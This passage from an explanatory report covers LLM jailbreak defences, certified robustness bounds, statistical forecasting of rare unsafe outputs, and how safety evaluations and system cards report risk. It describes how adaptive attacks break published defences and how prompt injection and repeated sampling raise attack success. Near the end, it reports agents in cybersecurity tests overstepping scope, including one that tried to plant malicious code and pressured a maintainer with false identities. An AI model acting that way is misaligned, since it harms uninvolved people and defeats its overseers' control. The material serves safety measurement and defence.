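If the detector flags 99% of the copies of a harmful request and β is 0.8, replacing three tokens cannot lower that share below 50.2%, so a system that blocks any prompt with more than half of its copies flagged will still block this one. With four replaced tokens, the guaranteed share drops to 40% and blocking is no longer guaranteed. Raising β to 0.9 would extend the guarantee to six tokens, but the detector would receive only a tenth of the text and might not recognise the request.

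The guarantees for real detectors are of similar size. Chen and colleagues broke most of the fixed defences they tested, and also calculated certificates for randomised ones. On requests from AdvBench, a GPT-4o safety detector that examined copies of each request with randomly replaced tokens was guaranteed to withstand any change of 2.02 tokens on average. A detector built on Llama-3-8B reached 6.41 tokens when the attacker could change only a padded area in the suffix.

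Randomised defences look much stronger than this when attacked. When Chen and colleagues attacked them with a 20-token suffix, between 62% and 88% of responses were still refusals. They doubt that the defences are this robust, because 20 tokens are enough to make a harmful request look harmless to a detector. The randomness probably made successful prompts harder to find without eliminating them. The true robustness lies somewhere in the wide range between the proven bounds and the attack results.

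Other certificates depend on assumptions about the attack. SmoothLLM alters random characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the model's responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out its certificate. If each altered copy has a 70% chance of being harmless, there is a 95% chance that at least five out of ten copies will be harmless. Using ten copies takes ten times the usual computation. The proof assumes that the attacker's suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that it stops working once k of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces this with the weaker assumption that the suffix usually stops working. Neither version covers a suffix that still works after a few characters change, so an attacker who finds one can avoid both guarantees.

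All of these sets contain an enormous number of prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 475 billion ways to replace two tokens in a request of 20, and erase-and-check covers some 10⁹⁴ suffixes. But every prompt in the first set shares 18 tokens with the original request, and every prompt in the second contains the whole request. An ordinary paraphrase may share almost no tokens with the original, and Angell and colleagues found that paraphrasing alone could raise the risk by several orders of magnitude. Extending smoothing to paraphrases would mean allowing nearly every token to change, which would bring βᵈ close to zero and make the bound worthless.

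Research in 2025 and 2026 has made these defences easier to use but has not removed this limit. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* keeps the system instructions fixed and randomly removes parts of the user's query. It assumes that the query contains the whole attack, which would be false if an agent read a web page with a hidden instruction, unless the developer treated the page as part of the query. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) analyses smoothing defences in general and offers one that a company could put in front of a closed model, because it doesn't need access to the model's internals. The paper reports that this defence is effective against adaptive attacks, but tests don't prove that it would stop attacks that weren't tried. Conversations remain a separate problem. *Towards Realistic Guarantees*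 cites work in which manipulation over several turns raised attack success by up to 32 percentage points.

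## Forecasting deployment risk from a small test

Suppose a safety test has a thousand queries and the deployment has a billion, all drawn from the same distribution D. The riskiest query has about a one-in-a-million chance of being in the test, so the highest risk in the test almost certainly understates the highest risk in deployment.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, try to forecast deployment risk from a small test. They measure R(x) for each test query, see how fast the risk climbs from the top 1% of queries to the top 0.1%, and assume it keeps climbing at the same rate. They then estimate the risk that one query in n exceeds and use it as their forecast of the largest risk among n queries. The method can work even if every answer sampled in the test was safe, provided the evaluator can measure each query's small probability of an unsafe answer.

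### The Gumbel-tail method

The forecast takes four steps, using natural logarithms throughout:

1. Convert each query's risk p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
2. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the survival probability S of each, which is the chance that a random query scores higher. In a test of m queries, the estimate for the i-th highest score is i/(m + 1).
3. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to these ten points by least squares.
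4. Extend the line to S = 1/n and convert the score there back into a risk.

The double logarithm maps probabilities between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line, with higher values for riskier queries. The evaluator can therefore extrapolate any distance on this scale and still get a valid probability.

To find the score that one query in n exceeds, set S to 1/n in the equation of the line. Since log(1/n) = −log n,

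−log n = aψ + b

ψ = −(log n + b) / a

Jones and colleagues print the last step with log n − b in the brackets, which is a sign error. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the correct version. Undoing the first logarithm turns the score back into a risk:

−log p = e^(−ψ) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. Each tenfold increase in n therefore divides −log p by the same factor.

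Suppose the top 1% of test queries start at a risk of one in a million and the top 0.1% at one in ten thousand. Then −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and the forecast assumes that it will fall by another third each time the top fraction shrinks by a further factor of ten.

| Number of queries n | −log p | Risk that one query in n exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
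| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 2.7 | 6.5% |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 45% |

Here a is about −5.7 and b is about −19.5. The misprinted formula would give a forecast of over 99% at 10,000 queries instead of 0.2%.

The same line also gives a forecast of aggregate risk, the chance of at least one unsafe answer. At 100,000 queries, this risk is forecast to be about 12%. That is roughly seven times the forecast for the riskiest query, because many queries with slightly lower risks add to the total.

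The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. One of its main theorems concerns the largest of many independent draws. If the distribution of this maximum settles into a fixed shape after suitable rescaling, the shape must be one of three types. In the Gumbel type, with location μ and scale β,

S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β)) ≈ e^(−(ψ − μ)/β) for large ψ

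Taking logarithms gives log S ≈ (μ − ψ)/β, a straight line in ψ with slope −1/β. The theorem does not determine which of the three types applies to a model's risks. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel type by analogy with training, comparing drawing more queries to adding more optimisation. In training, the logarithm of a model's average error falls roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of computing power rises. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but only tests can show whether it works.

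### How accurate were the forecasts?

For the main tests, Jones and colleagues chose ten categories of dangerous chemical information and nine of biological information. For each category, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries designed to draw out a harmful fact. The researchers removed queries that contained the key word of the answer, then measured the risks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the corresponding base models.

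To avoid the cost of repeated sampling, they relied in most tests on the first two of these three stand-ins for a harmful answer:

- the probability of one particular sentence that states the fact
- the probability of the key word in that sentence, given the words before it
- the share of sampled answers that contain the key word anywhere.

The first two measures need only one run of the model per query. But the particular sentence is only one of many ways to reveal the fact, and the key-word measure works only if the attacker can write the beginning of the model's answer. Angell and colleagues criticise the reliance on hand-made stand-ins and instead use importance sampling to make their own forecasts for unseen paraphrases.

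To check the forecasts, the researchers drew test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared the forecasts with the risks measured in much larger sets. For comparison, they also made forecasts with a log-normal fit, which fits a bell curve to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives mean errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low. The last two rows come from separate tests of misaligned actions.

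| Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Largest risk, particular sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold, key word | 0.80 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, particular sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Largest risk of a misaligned action | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that induce a misaligned action | 1.05 | 4.1 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, yet 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts of the largest risk were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Most forecasts were thus useful, but a minority were very bad, and the method gave no uncertainty range to help a developer tell them apart. Larger tests improved accuracy, with 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 falling within a factor of ten.

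The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the largest risk 34% of the time, and the log-normal fit did so 72% of the time. The log-normal fit depends mostly on ordinary queries, and its error in estimating the share of queries above a threshold grew from 3.3 to 4.0 as the test grew from 100 to 1,000 queries.

In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues used the third stand-in and sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries. The mean error for the largest risk was 0.17, a factor of 1.5, compared with 0.47 for reusing the highest risk in the test. These risks were large enough to measure by sampling, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale, so the result doesn't show that the method would be this accurate for much rarer failures.

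### Misaligned actions and red-teaming

A model can also behave badly without an attacker. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants working in areas such as sales or medicine. They then put 107 two-choice questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each question, one answer favored the model seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They defined risk as the probability that the model would choose that answer.

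The mean error for the largest probability was 0.05 on the ordinary 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. But a developer needs the forecast most when no system prompt in the test has pushed the probability above 0.5. In those cases the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, a much smaller advantage. The two methods had similar errors when the researchers combined answers in groups of ten questions. Choices between two written options are also weak evidence of what a model would do in open-ended work.

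The forecasts can also help plan red-teaming. With a fixed budget, a red team might buy 50,000 attack prompts from a cheap model or 5,000 from a better one that costs ten times as much. Jones and colleagues used small samples from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to forecast which option would produce the most effective prompt. They chose correctly in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was more often correct. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100. The stakes are low in this use, because a wrong forecast wastes some computing time but doesn't put an unsafe model into use.

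### When the tail bends or hides something

Even if the tail is perfectly straight, the forecast is too high on average. Schwarzer and Niekum show that a line fitted to ten points is too steep on average, because the highest test scores usually lie further out in the tail than the i/(m + 1) rule places them. For a hundredfold extrapolation, their calculation implies that a true risk of 1.7% in the earlier example would typically produce a forecast of around 6%. This bias may help explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated the largest risk more often than they underestimated it.

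If the tail bends so that high scores become rare faster than the line implies, the forecast is too high, and if they become rare more slowly, it is too low. The theorem about maxima doesn't rule out such bends at practical sample sizes. For example, a normal distribution belongs to the Gumbel type, but its log survival probability is a curve that straightens only gradually.

Forecasts from a small test can miss failures that occur only on a rare kind of query. Suppose one query in 50,000 uses an obscure language in which the model's refusals fail. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of including none of them, while a deployment of a million queries would include about 20. If the test includes none, its ten highest scores all come from queries in other languages, and fitting a better curve to those scores would not help because they contain no information about the obscure language.

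Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real users' messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They selected messages marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven open models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. An offensive first word is a minor failure, and most of these models are much smaller than commercial ones. Still, the forecast underestimated the risk on real messages, which is the dangerous kind of error, whereas most of the errors on Jones and colleagues' machine-written queries were overestimates.

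Their remedy is to change the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a collection of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, use the test set to forecast risk on the deployment set, and train the model to reduce the forecast error. They tried this on a game in which users try to extract a secret password. The squared forecast error on new passwords fell by a factor of about 60, and the highest probability of a leak also fell.

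The safety improvement depended on a restriction in Schwarzer and Niekum's main method, which ignores any training signal that would raise a query's risk. In an earlier run without this restriction, the forecasts became more accurate, but the highest leak probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5 because the optimiser reduced the forecast error by making the model riskier. A developer who tried this method would still need to check the trained model with measurements not used in training, as Schwarzer and Niekum did by sampling longer answers.

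### When attackers change the distribution

The forecast also requires test and deployment queries to come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and consider only attackers who do not adapt to the model. Returning to the example, suppose the fitted line describes D perfectly, but attackers send every kind of high-risk query M times as often as D does. Their survival probability at each high score is M × S, so

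log(M × S) = aψ + b + log M

The slope is unchanged and the line moves up by log M. Setting the new survival probability to 1/n gives the same score as setting the old one to 1/(M × n), so the attackers' n queries are as dangerous as M × n ordinary ones. If M is 100, the largest risk among 10,000 of their queries is about 6.5%, the figure in the table for a million ordinary queries. The developer's forecast of 0.2% would then be too low by a factor of 30. A better fit can't correct the error, because the test queries contain no information about M.

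The error is even larger for an attacker who already knows one very effective prompt. According to the same line, only about one query in 10¹⁴ has a risk of 0.9 or more, but the attacker can send such a query every time.

In the password game, Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test queries only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment queries from the others. The mean squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83, which means the typical miss grew from 1.8 to 3.7 powers of ten. They also prove that two distributions can be very close by standard overall measures and still differ by any amount in their tails, if the deployment is large enough. A developer therefore can't justify a forecast by showing that test and deployment queries are similar overall.

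Training on samples from the stronger attacks restored most of the accuracy in the password game, but this requires having those samples in advance. Jones and colleagues suggest building the test from past usage or a small public trial. This would capture attacks people already use, but not those they will invent in response to the new model.

Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. Forecasting from a thousand queries to a billion is a factor of a million, well beyond the range they checked. In Anthropic's public summary, they present the method as a way to act on rare risks before release, but they give no example of a release decision that relied on it.

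They also propose to continue forecasting after release by tracking the highest risk in live traffic and refitting the line as queries arrive. A new kind of attack would enter the data once someone used it. The developer might still have time to respond before the attack spread, if it could measure the risk of enough live queries to include it.

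## How safety evaluations use these measures

Published safety tests most often report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtained an unsafe answer. This rate depends heavily on how the evaluator ran the test, as well as on the model. On one set of 160 requests, one team sampled a single answer per request from Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model, and got a rate of 31%. Another team sampled 50 answers per request and got 83%. Neither team added any attack to the requests. The second test also used a high temperature and a different judge, but most of the gap probably comes from the extra attempts.

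### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, compare the attack success rate to the survival rate in a clinical trial. If 65% of patients on a new drug survive and 40% of the others do, those rates describe the patients in the trial. Doctors want to know about future patients, so they treat the rates as estimates for a wider population. An evaluator who calls one model safer than another likewise makes a claim about requests and answers outside the test.

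The population figure behind an attack success rate is the attack success probability. To define it, an evaluator has to specify what counts as success, which distribution the harmful requests come from, and what the attacker knows and can do. The evaluator also needs a rule for combining several attempts at the same request. Let G be the distribution of requests, and let x(g) be the input that the attack makes out of request g. With one answer per request, the rate estimates

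one-attempt success = Σ G(g) × R(x(g)), summed over every request g

If the evaluator samples k independent answers to the same input and counts the request as broken when any of them is unsafe, the rate estimates

k-attempt success = Σ G(g) × [1 − (1 − R(x(g)))ᵏ]

The one-attempt figure is an average risk over the inputs this attack produces. The k-attempt figure is a budget-limited risk for an attacker who repeats those inputs. Neither is a worst-case risk, because a different attack might succeed more often.

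A reader can't tell which quantity a rate estimates unless the evaluator reports all of the following.

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The rate is an average over these requests, and some may not be harmful at all |
| Sampling settings | Temperature and similar settings change R(x) without any change to the model |
| Judge | Its errors enter the rate and can differ between models and attacks |
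| Attempts | One success in 400 tries and one success in one try both count as a broken request |
| Access | An attacker may have the weights or only the answers, and the developer's filters may be on or off |
| Adaptation | An attacker may use a fixed list of prompts or rewrite each prompt after reading the last answer |

The studies that Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed often defined the rate ambiguously, and the published code often left out the calculation. Readers can seldom fix these problems afterwards unless the researchers kept very detailed records.

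### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues require that the two population figures be worth comparing and that each test measure its figure accurately.

Their main example of a comparison that fails the first condition involves two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. One leaves the request unchanged and samples the model under many decoder settings. The other, GCG, searches for a string of tokens to add to the request. The published success rates were 89% for the sampling attack and 31% for GCG, and the original researchers concluded that the sampling attack was more effective. But the sampling attack drew eight answers at each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG got a single answer, using the string it had reached after 500 steps. A request with a 1% risk per answer has a 98% chance of producing at least one unsafe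 answer in 392.

A fairer test would also give GCG 392 attempts, using strings from different stages of its search. Even then, the attacks would take different amounts of effort, since GCG needs the model's weights and considerable computation before its first attempt. For a developer deciding which attack to worry about, money or hours may be a better basis for comparison.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether the decoder settings made Llama 2 more vulnerable. For 100 requests, they drew 49 answers at each of 49 settings. With one answer per request, the success rate stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one unsafe answer in 49 rose steadily with temperature.

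The explanation is that raising the temperature spread the risk over more requests. It lowered the risk of many requests but raised that of others from practically zero to slightly above it, so the average barely moved. Suppose two requests have risks of 0.4 and 0 at a low temperature, and 0.3 and 0.1 at a higher one. The average is 0.2 both times. After 49 attempts at each request, only the first will have produced an unsafe output at the low temperature, while both almost certainly will have at the higher one.

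Repeated sampling is therefore a strong attack by itself. The 83% for Llama 2 7B Chat came from just asking 50 times at a temperature of 2.0. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 attempts per request, the best method reached 88% on the same model and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so their figures are not strictly comparable. Still, anyone who presents a new attack ought to show that it beats plain repetition with the same number of attempts. Current models refuse far more reliably than Llama 2, so the size of the effect may well differ for them.

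A comparison can also fail because the test doesn't measure what it is meant to. The 160 requests were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, but one was for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests in the "political activities" category. Seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable, so a success rate above 80% in that category is weak evidence about safety.

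Judge errors can distort a comparison even when the judge is equally accurate on both models. In one of their examples, two models each give unsafe answers half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. But it wrongly flags safe answers more often for one model and misses unsafe answers more often for the other, so the expected measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. They recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and each attack.

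None of this applies to red-teaming that only looks for examples of failure, because one working jailbreak proves that a weakness exists, whatever the success rate.

### What greedy tests miss

Many evaluators use greedy decoding because it makes results easier to repeat. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that this hides the most important failures. They report that tests using a single deterministic answer systematically underestimate rare dangerous outputs, which appear only when the evaluator samples many answers to many variants of a prompt. Determinism also helps an attacker who has found a working prompt, because that prompt will work every time.

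If the one-answer success rate hardly depends on temperature, as the Llama 2 experiments suggest, a greedy test may estimate the average risk over a set of requests fairly well. But that estimate can be far too low when an attacker repeats the request, as Angell and colleagues found with Llama-3.1-8B.

Joshi and colleagues distinguish three things an evaluator might want to reproduce. Bitwise determinism means getting exactly the same text each time. Distributional reproducibility means getting the same frequencies of different outcomes, even if individual answers vary. Semantic stability means the meaning or result stays the same when the wording changes. Safety tests mainly require distributional reproducibility, since R(x) is itself a frequency.

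The paper's claim that deterministic inference "kills" overstates the conflict between reproducibility and random sampling. An evaluator can draw 10,000 random answers, record the random seed for each, and with suitable software replay any of them exactly. A greedy test is also the right one for a product that uses greedy decoding, provided the evaluator varies the wording of the prompts.

### What recent reports measure

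OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports several of these measures side by side. A system card is a developer's description of a model's tests and safeguards at release.

To test ordinary harmful requests, OpenAI uses conversations based on real cases that existing models did not yet handle well. It introduced this set after models had nearly reached the top score on an older, easier one. The resulting error rates measure average risk over deliberately hard cases. OpenAI warns that they do not represent average traffic, so multiplying them by the number of daily conversations would not give a reliable estimate of incidents.

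OpenAI also tests a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, which attacking models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. This gives the newer model an advantage. Suppose two models each fail on 1% of all possible attack prompts, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made only of prompts that defeated the older model, the older model fails 100% of the time and the newer one 1%, although they are equally safe. OpenAI acknowledges that low scores for its previous models were to be expected. Half of the prompts come from an attacker whose output was not used to train Astra. This guards against a different problem, that Astra has merely learned to recognise its training examples.

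In a third test, the attackers read the model's answers and change their approach over several turns. OpenAI calls the result the "worst-case defender success rate". The model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe help in all n attempts. Subtracting this rate from one gives a budget-limited risk rather than a true worst case, because the test covers only the attackers OpenAI used and the attempts it gave them.

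In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. OpenAI reports that the average share of queries in which the model resisted these attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about 18-fold. If every query carried the same independent risk, an attacker with 100 queries would have had a 98% chance of succeeding at least once before the improvement and a 19% chance after it. With 1,000 queries, the chance after the improvement would be 88%, though it would be lower if some targets were much harder than others.

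Anthropic publishes attack success rates by number of attempts. In the November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, prompt injections on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate after a hundred attempts would have been about 99%, so some of the attacker's goals were evidently much harder to achieve than others.

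MLCommons, an industry consortium, turns violation rates into grades. In version 1.0 of its AILuminate benchmark, a system earns "Excellent" if fewer than 0.1% of its answers violate the benchmark's rules, which could still mean nearly a thousand violations in a million answers. The other grades are relative to a reference system built from openly available models. "Very Good" means less than half the reference system's violations, "Good" means between half and one and a half times as many, "Fair" up to three times and "Poor" more than that. The test uses ordinary harmful requests without jailbreaks, so the grade summarises the average risk on such requests.

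The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that the time for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. This measure reports the effort needed for a success, rather than the success rate within a fixed budget. The result depends on who the experts are and what tools they have. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A time measured without such a tool could overstate the effort needed by an attacker who has one.

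| Report | Published figure | Kind of risk |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, difficult conversations | Share of safe responses | Average, over a hard set |
| OpenAI, fixed jailbreaks | Share of attacks refused | Average, over a fixed list of attacks |
| OpenAI, multi-turn attackers | Share with no failure in n attempts | Budget-limited |
| OpenAI, prompt injection | Share of queries resisted | Average, over an attacker's queries |
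| Anthropic, prompt injection | Success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts | Budget-limited |
| MLCommons, AILuminate | Grade from a violation rate | Average |
| AISI, universal jailbreaks | Expert time to first success | Budget-limited |

No row gives an upper limit on worst-case risk, and results on fixed attacks can be a very poor guide to results on adaptive ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. These attacks usually succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences.

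OpenAI says its jailbreak tests examine the model alone, while the public product adds classifiers and other safeguards that an attacker must also get past. It also trains new models against automated attackers and then tests them with attackers held out of training, so it no longer relies only on a fixed list of attacks. Other defenders accept that any single defence will fail and present theirs as a layer to combine with monitoring. The jailbreak rate for a model alone is therefore not a good measure of the risk to the public. But the chance of getting past every layer equals the product of the chances for each one only if the layers fail independently. An adaptive attacker looks for one prompt that gets past them all, so evaluators also need to attack the complete system.

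### Agents that exceed their instructions

Evaluators differ in which agent actions they count as unsafe. AISI defines cheating on a cybersecurity test as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve the task's goal, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Every model AISI tested attempted this at least sometimes, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests.

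In September 2026, AISI published a more specific test of supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that the real target depends on. The test was simulated, and nobody had asked the models to attack anything outside the task. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

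In OpenAI's own tests, however, Astra behaved more safely than Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites an OpenAI test in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

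These results are consistent with one another because each averages over different tasks and uses a different unsafe set. Astra may respect a clearly marked target more reliably than Sol and still be more likely to complete a complicated attack by a route the instructions don't mention. Greater skill could contribute to this higher completion rate, because AISI's figure counts completed attacks and a less capable model may try and fail. The results do rule out a general statement that one model is a certain number of times safer than the other.

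AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which the Institute gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge on two simulated networks, with live internet access and the developers' cyber classifiers turned off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to press a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

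Ten out of 122 runs is 8.2%, with an exact 95% interval of 4.0% to 14.6%. That interval means little because the ten runs are concentrated in one model. AISI attributes one of them to Sol, which leaves nine for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and none for the other five models.

| Model | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 10.0% to 36.0% |
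| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 14.9% |
| Five other models together | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 4.0% to 14.6% |

The pooled rate of 8.2% depends on how many runs each model got, so it does not describe any single model. If Mythos 5 had done the other five models' 44 runs and behaved as before, the pooled rate would have been about 16%. The two networks are also too few to represent cybersecurity tasks in general. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the challenge, although AISI notes that similar behaviour occurred in runs with the correct instructions.

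More basically, the interval's formula assumes that the runs were independent, and they may not have been. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. Some of the ten runs may have gone wrong because an earlier one did, in which case the 122 runs carry less information than the formula assumes and the interval should be wider.

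The unsafe set was not entirely clear either. AISI meant to authorise attacks only on the simulated networks, but OpenAI says nobody explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. An evaluator who counts only violations of a stated instruction might find fewer unsafe outputs in the same transcripts.

The choice of denominator can greatly change the apparent risk. After disclosing four incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic searched its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Dividing four by 9.2 million gives a rate of about one in 2.3 million, but all four incidents happened in evaluations from a single partner. In those evaluations, Claude was told it had no internet access, but a mistake had connected it to the open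 internet. The risk under those rare conditions could be high. The search and review could also have missed incidents.

### Estimating risk while a model is in use

The same probabilities can help a developer decide whether to stop an answer before the model has finished it. *ProbGuard* learns to estimate the risk of a partly written answer in three steps:

1. Stop a model after a few tokens and sample 16 possible continuations. The share that a judge labels unsafe is the target.
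2. Record the 50 most likely tokens at each step so far, with their probabilities. These show what the model might have written as well as what it did write.
3. Train a separate model to predict the target from the prompt and those probabilities.

In use, the system needs only the prediction, so it doesn't have to sample continuations. It also works without access to the protected model's internal activations.

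A useful risk prediction must be calibrated, meaning that about 10% of answers assigned a 10% risk turn out to be unsafe. On one set of prompts for Qwen3-8B, ProbGuard's predictions differed from measured risk by an average of 2.5 percentage points, compared with 9.8 for the best competing method. After processing the first ten tokens, ProbGuard limited the success rate of six established jailbreak attacks to at most 1%.

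The calibration tests are more informative about large risks than small ones. With 16 continuations, an answer whose true risk is 1% shows no unsafe continuation 85% of the time. The error measure also groups all predictions below 10% together, so it doesn't show whether the system distinguishes a risk of 5% from one in ten thousand. These limits matter little for stopping answers that will probably be harmful, but they mean the predictions can't replace the methods for estimating rare events. An attacker who knew about the system could also look for prompts that produce ten harmless tokens before harmful text.

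A developer may instead want a guarantee about a guardrail, a filter that blocks or allows each input or output. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, study guardrails made of a general-purpose model with written instructions. They look for instructions that let through as many harmless texts as possible while keeping the share of missed attacks below a limit α.

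The simpler of their two methods writes 20 candidate instructions using one set of data and tests them on another. For each candidate, it computes an exact upper bound on the missed-attack rate, made stricter to allow for the 20 comparisons. It discards every candidate whose bound exceeds α and, from the rest, keeps the one that lets through the largest number of harmless texts. If none qualifies, it returns nothing, which happened in four of 12 settings. The second method uses the results to rewrite the instructions, but limits the information it takes from the certification data so that the bound remains valid. It found acceptable instructions in all 12 settings.

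Missing fewer prompt injections sometimes meant blocking many more harmless texts. With GPT-4o mini as the guardrail and a limit of 10%, the second method missed 2% of prompt injections in one dataset but passed only 58% of harmless texts. At a limit of 20%, it missed 11% and passed 86%.

These limits are loose by the standards of rare-event work, and tighter ones would need far more data. If the method allows a 10% chance of error overall and divides it among 20 candidates, a candidate has to catch all of 51 attacks to get a 10% limit, and all of about 5,300 to get a 0.1% limit.

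The guarantee also holds only for independent attacks from the sampled distribution. Jawad and colleagues state that a change in the mix of attacks can invalidate it and that it doesn't cover adaptive attackers. They also tested guardrails against an attacker who could try up to 100 random variations of each attack. Guardrails from two ordinary optimisation methods eventually missed about 80% of attacks, while the one certified at 10% missed no more than 7%. This test result is encouraging, but it isn't part of the guarantee.

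### From numbers to a release decision

To decide whether to release a model, a developer needs an argument that connects these figures to harm, since the figures alone are not enough. AISI defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe within a particular training or deployment context. The argument starts from a claim, such as that the model will not appreciably increase the risk of a large cyberattack, and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support.

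OpenAI says its safeguards for Astra have to cover two routes to severe cyber harm: malicious people using the model, and the model taking unauthorised action itself. These risks need different measures. Misuse depends on what an attacker with realistic resources can achieve, so an average over ordinary requests would be the wrong evidence. For unauthorised action, the relevant measure is how often the model oversteps in the tasks it will perform, and a jailbreak rate is weak evidence of that.

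*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which AISI presented on its blog, shows how the misuse part could work. A hypothetical developer has a red team measure the effort needed to get past the safeguards. The developer uses a quantitative model to estimate how many would-be attackers that effort would deter, and how much harm the rest could do.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people a year would seek a model's help with a certain kind of attack, and that the red team needs 40 hours to find a jailbreak. If 2% would persist for 40 hours, 20 people get help. If one in a thousand people who get help would cause a disaster they could not have caused otherwise, the expected number of disasters is 0.02 a year. If someone then automates the search and cuts it to four hours, and 30% would persist that long, the expected number rises to 0.3 a year, even though the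 model hasn't changed.

The red team can measure the 40 hours, but the developer has to estimate the number of attackers, their persistence and their chance of success from much weaker evidence. The calculation is still useful because it shows which of these assumptions the decision depends on and gives the developer a reason to state in advance what would change the decision. If the acceptable limit is 0.05 disasters a year, the safety case fails if more than 5% of attackers would persist, and the developer can restrict access when a new jailbreak becomes easy enough for that to happen.

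The evidence that a model itself behaves safely is a set of tests with few or no failures. The weak step is inferring from these tests how the model will behave in real use. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.
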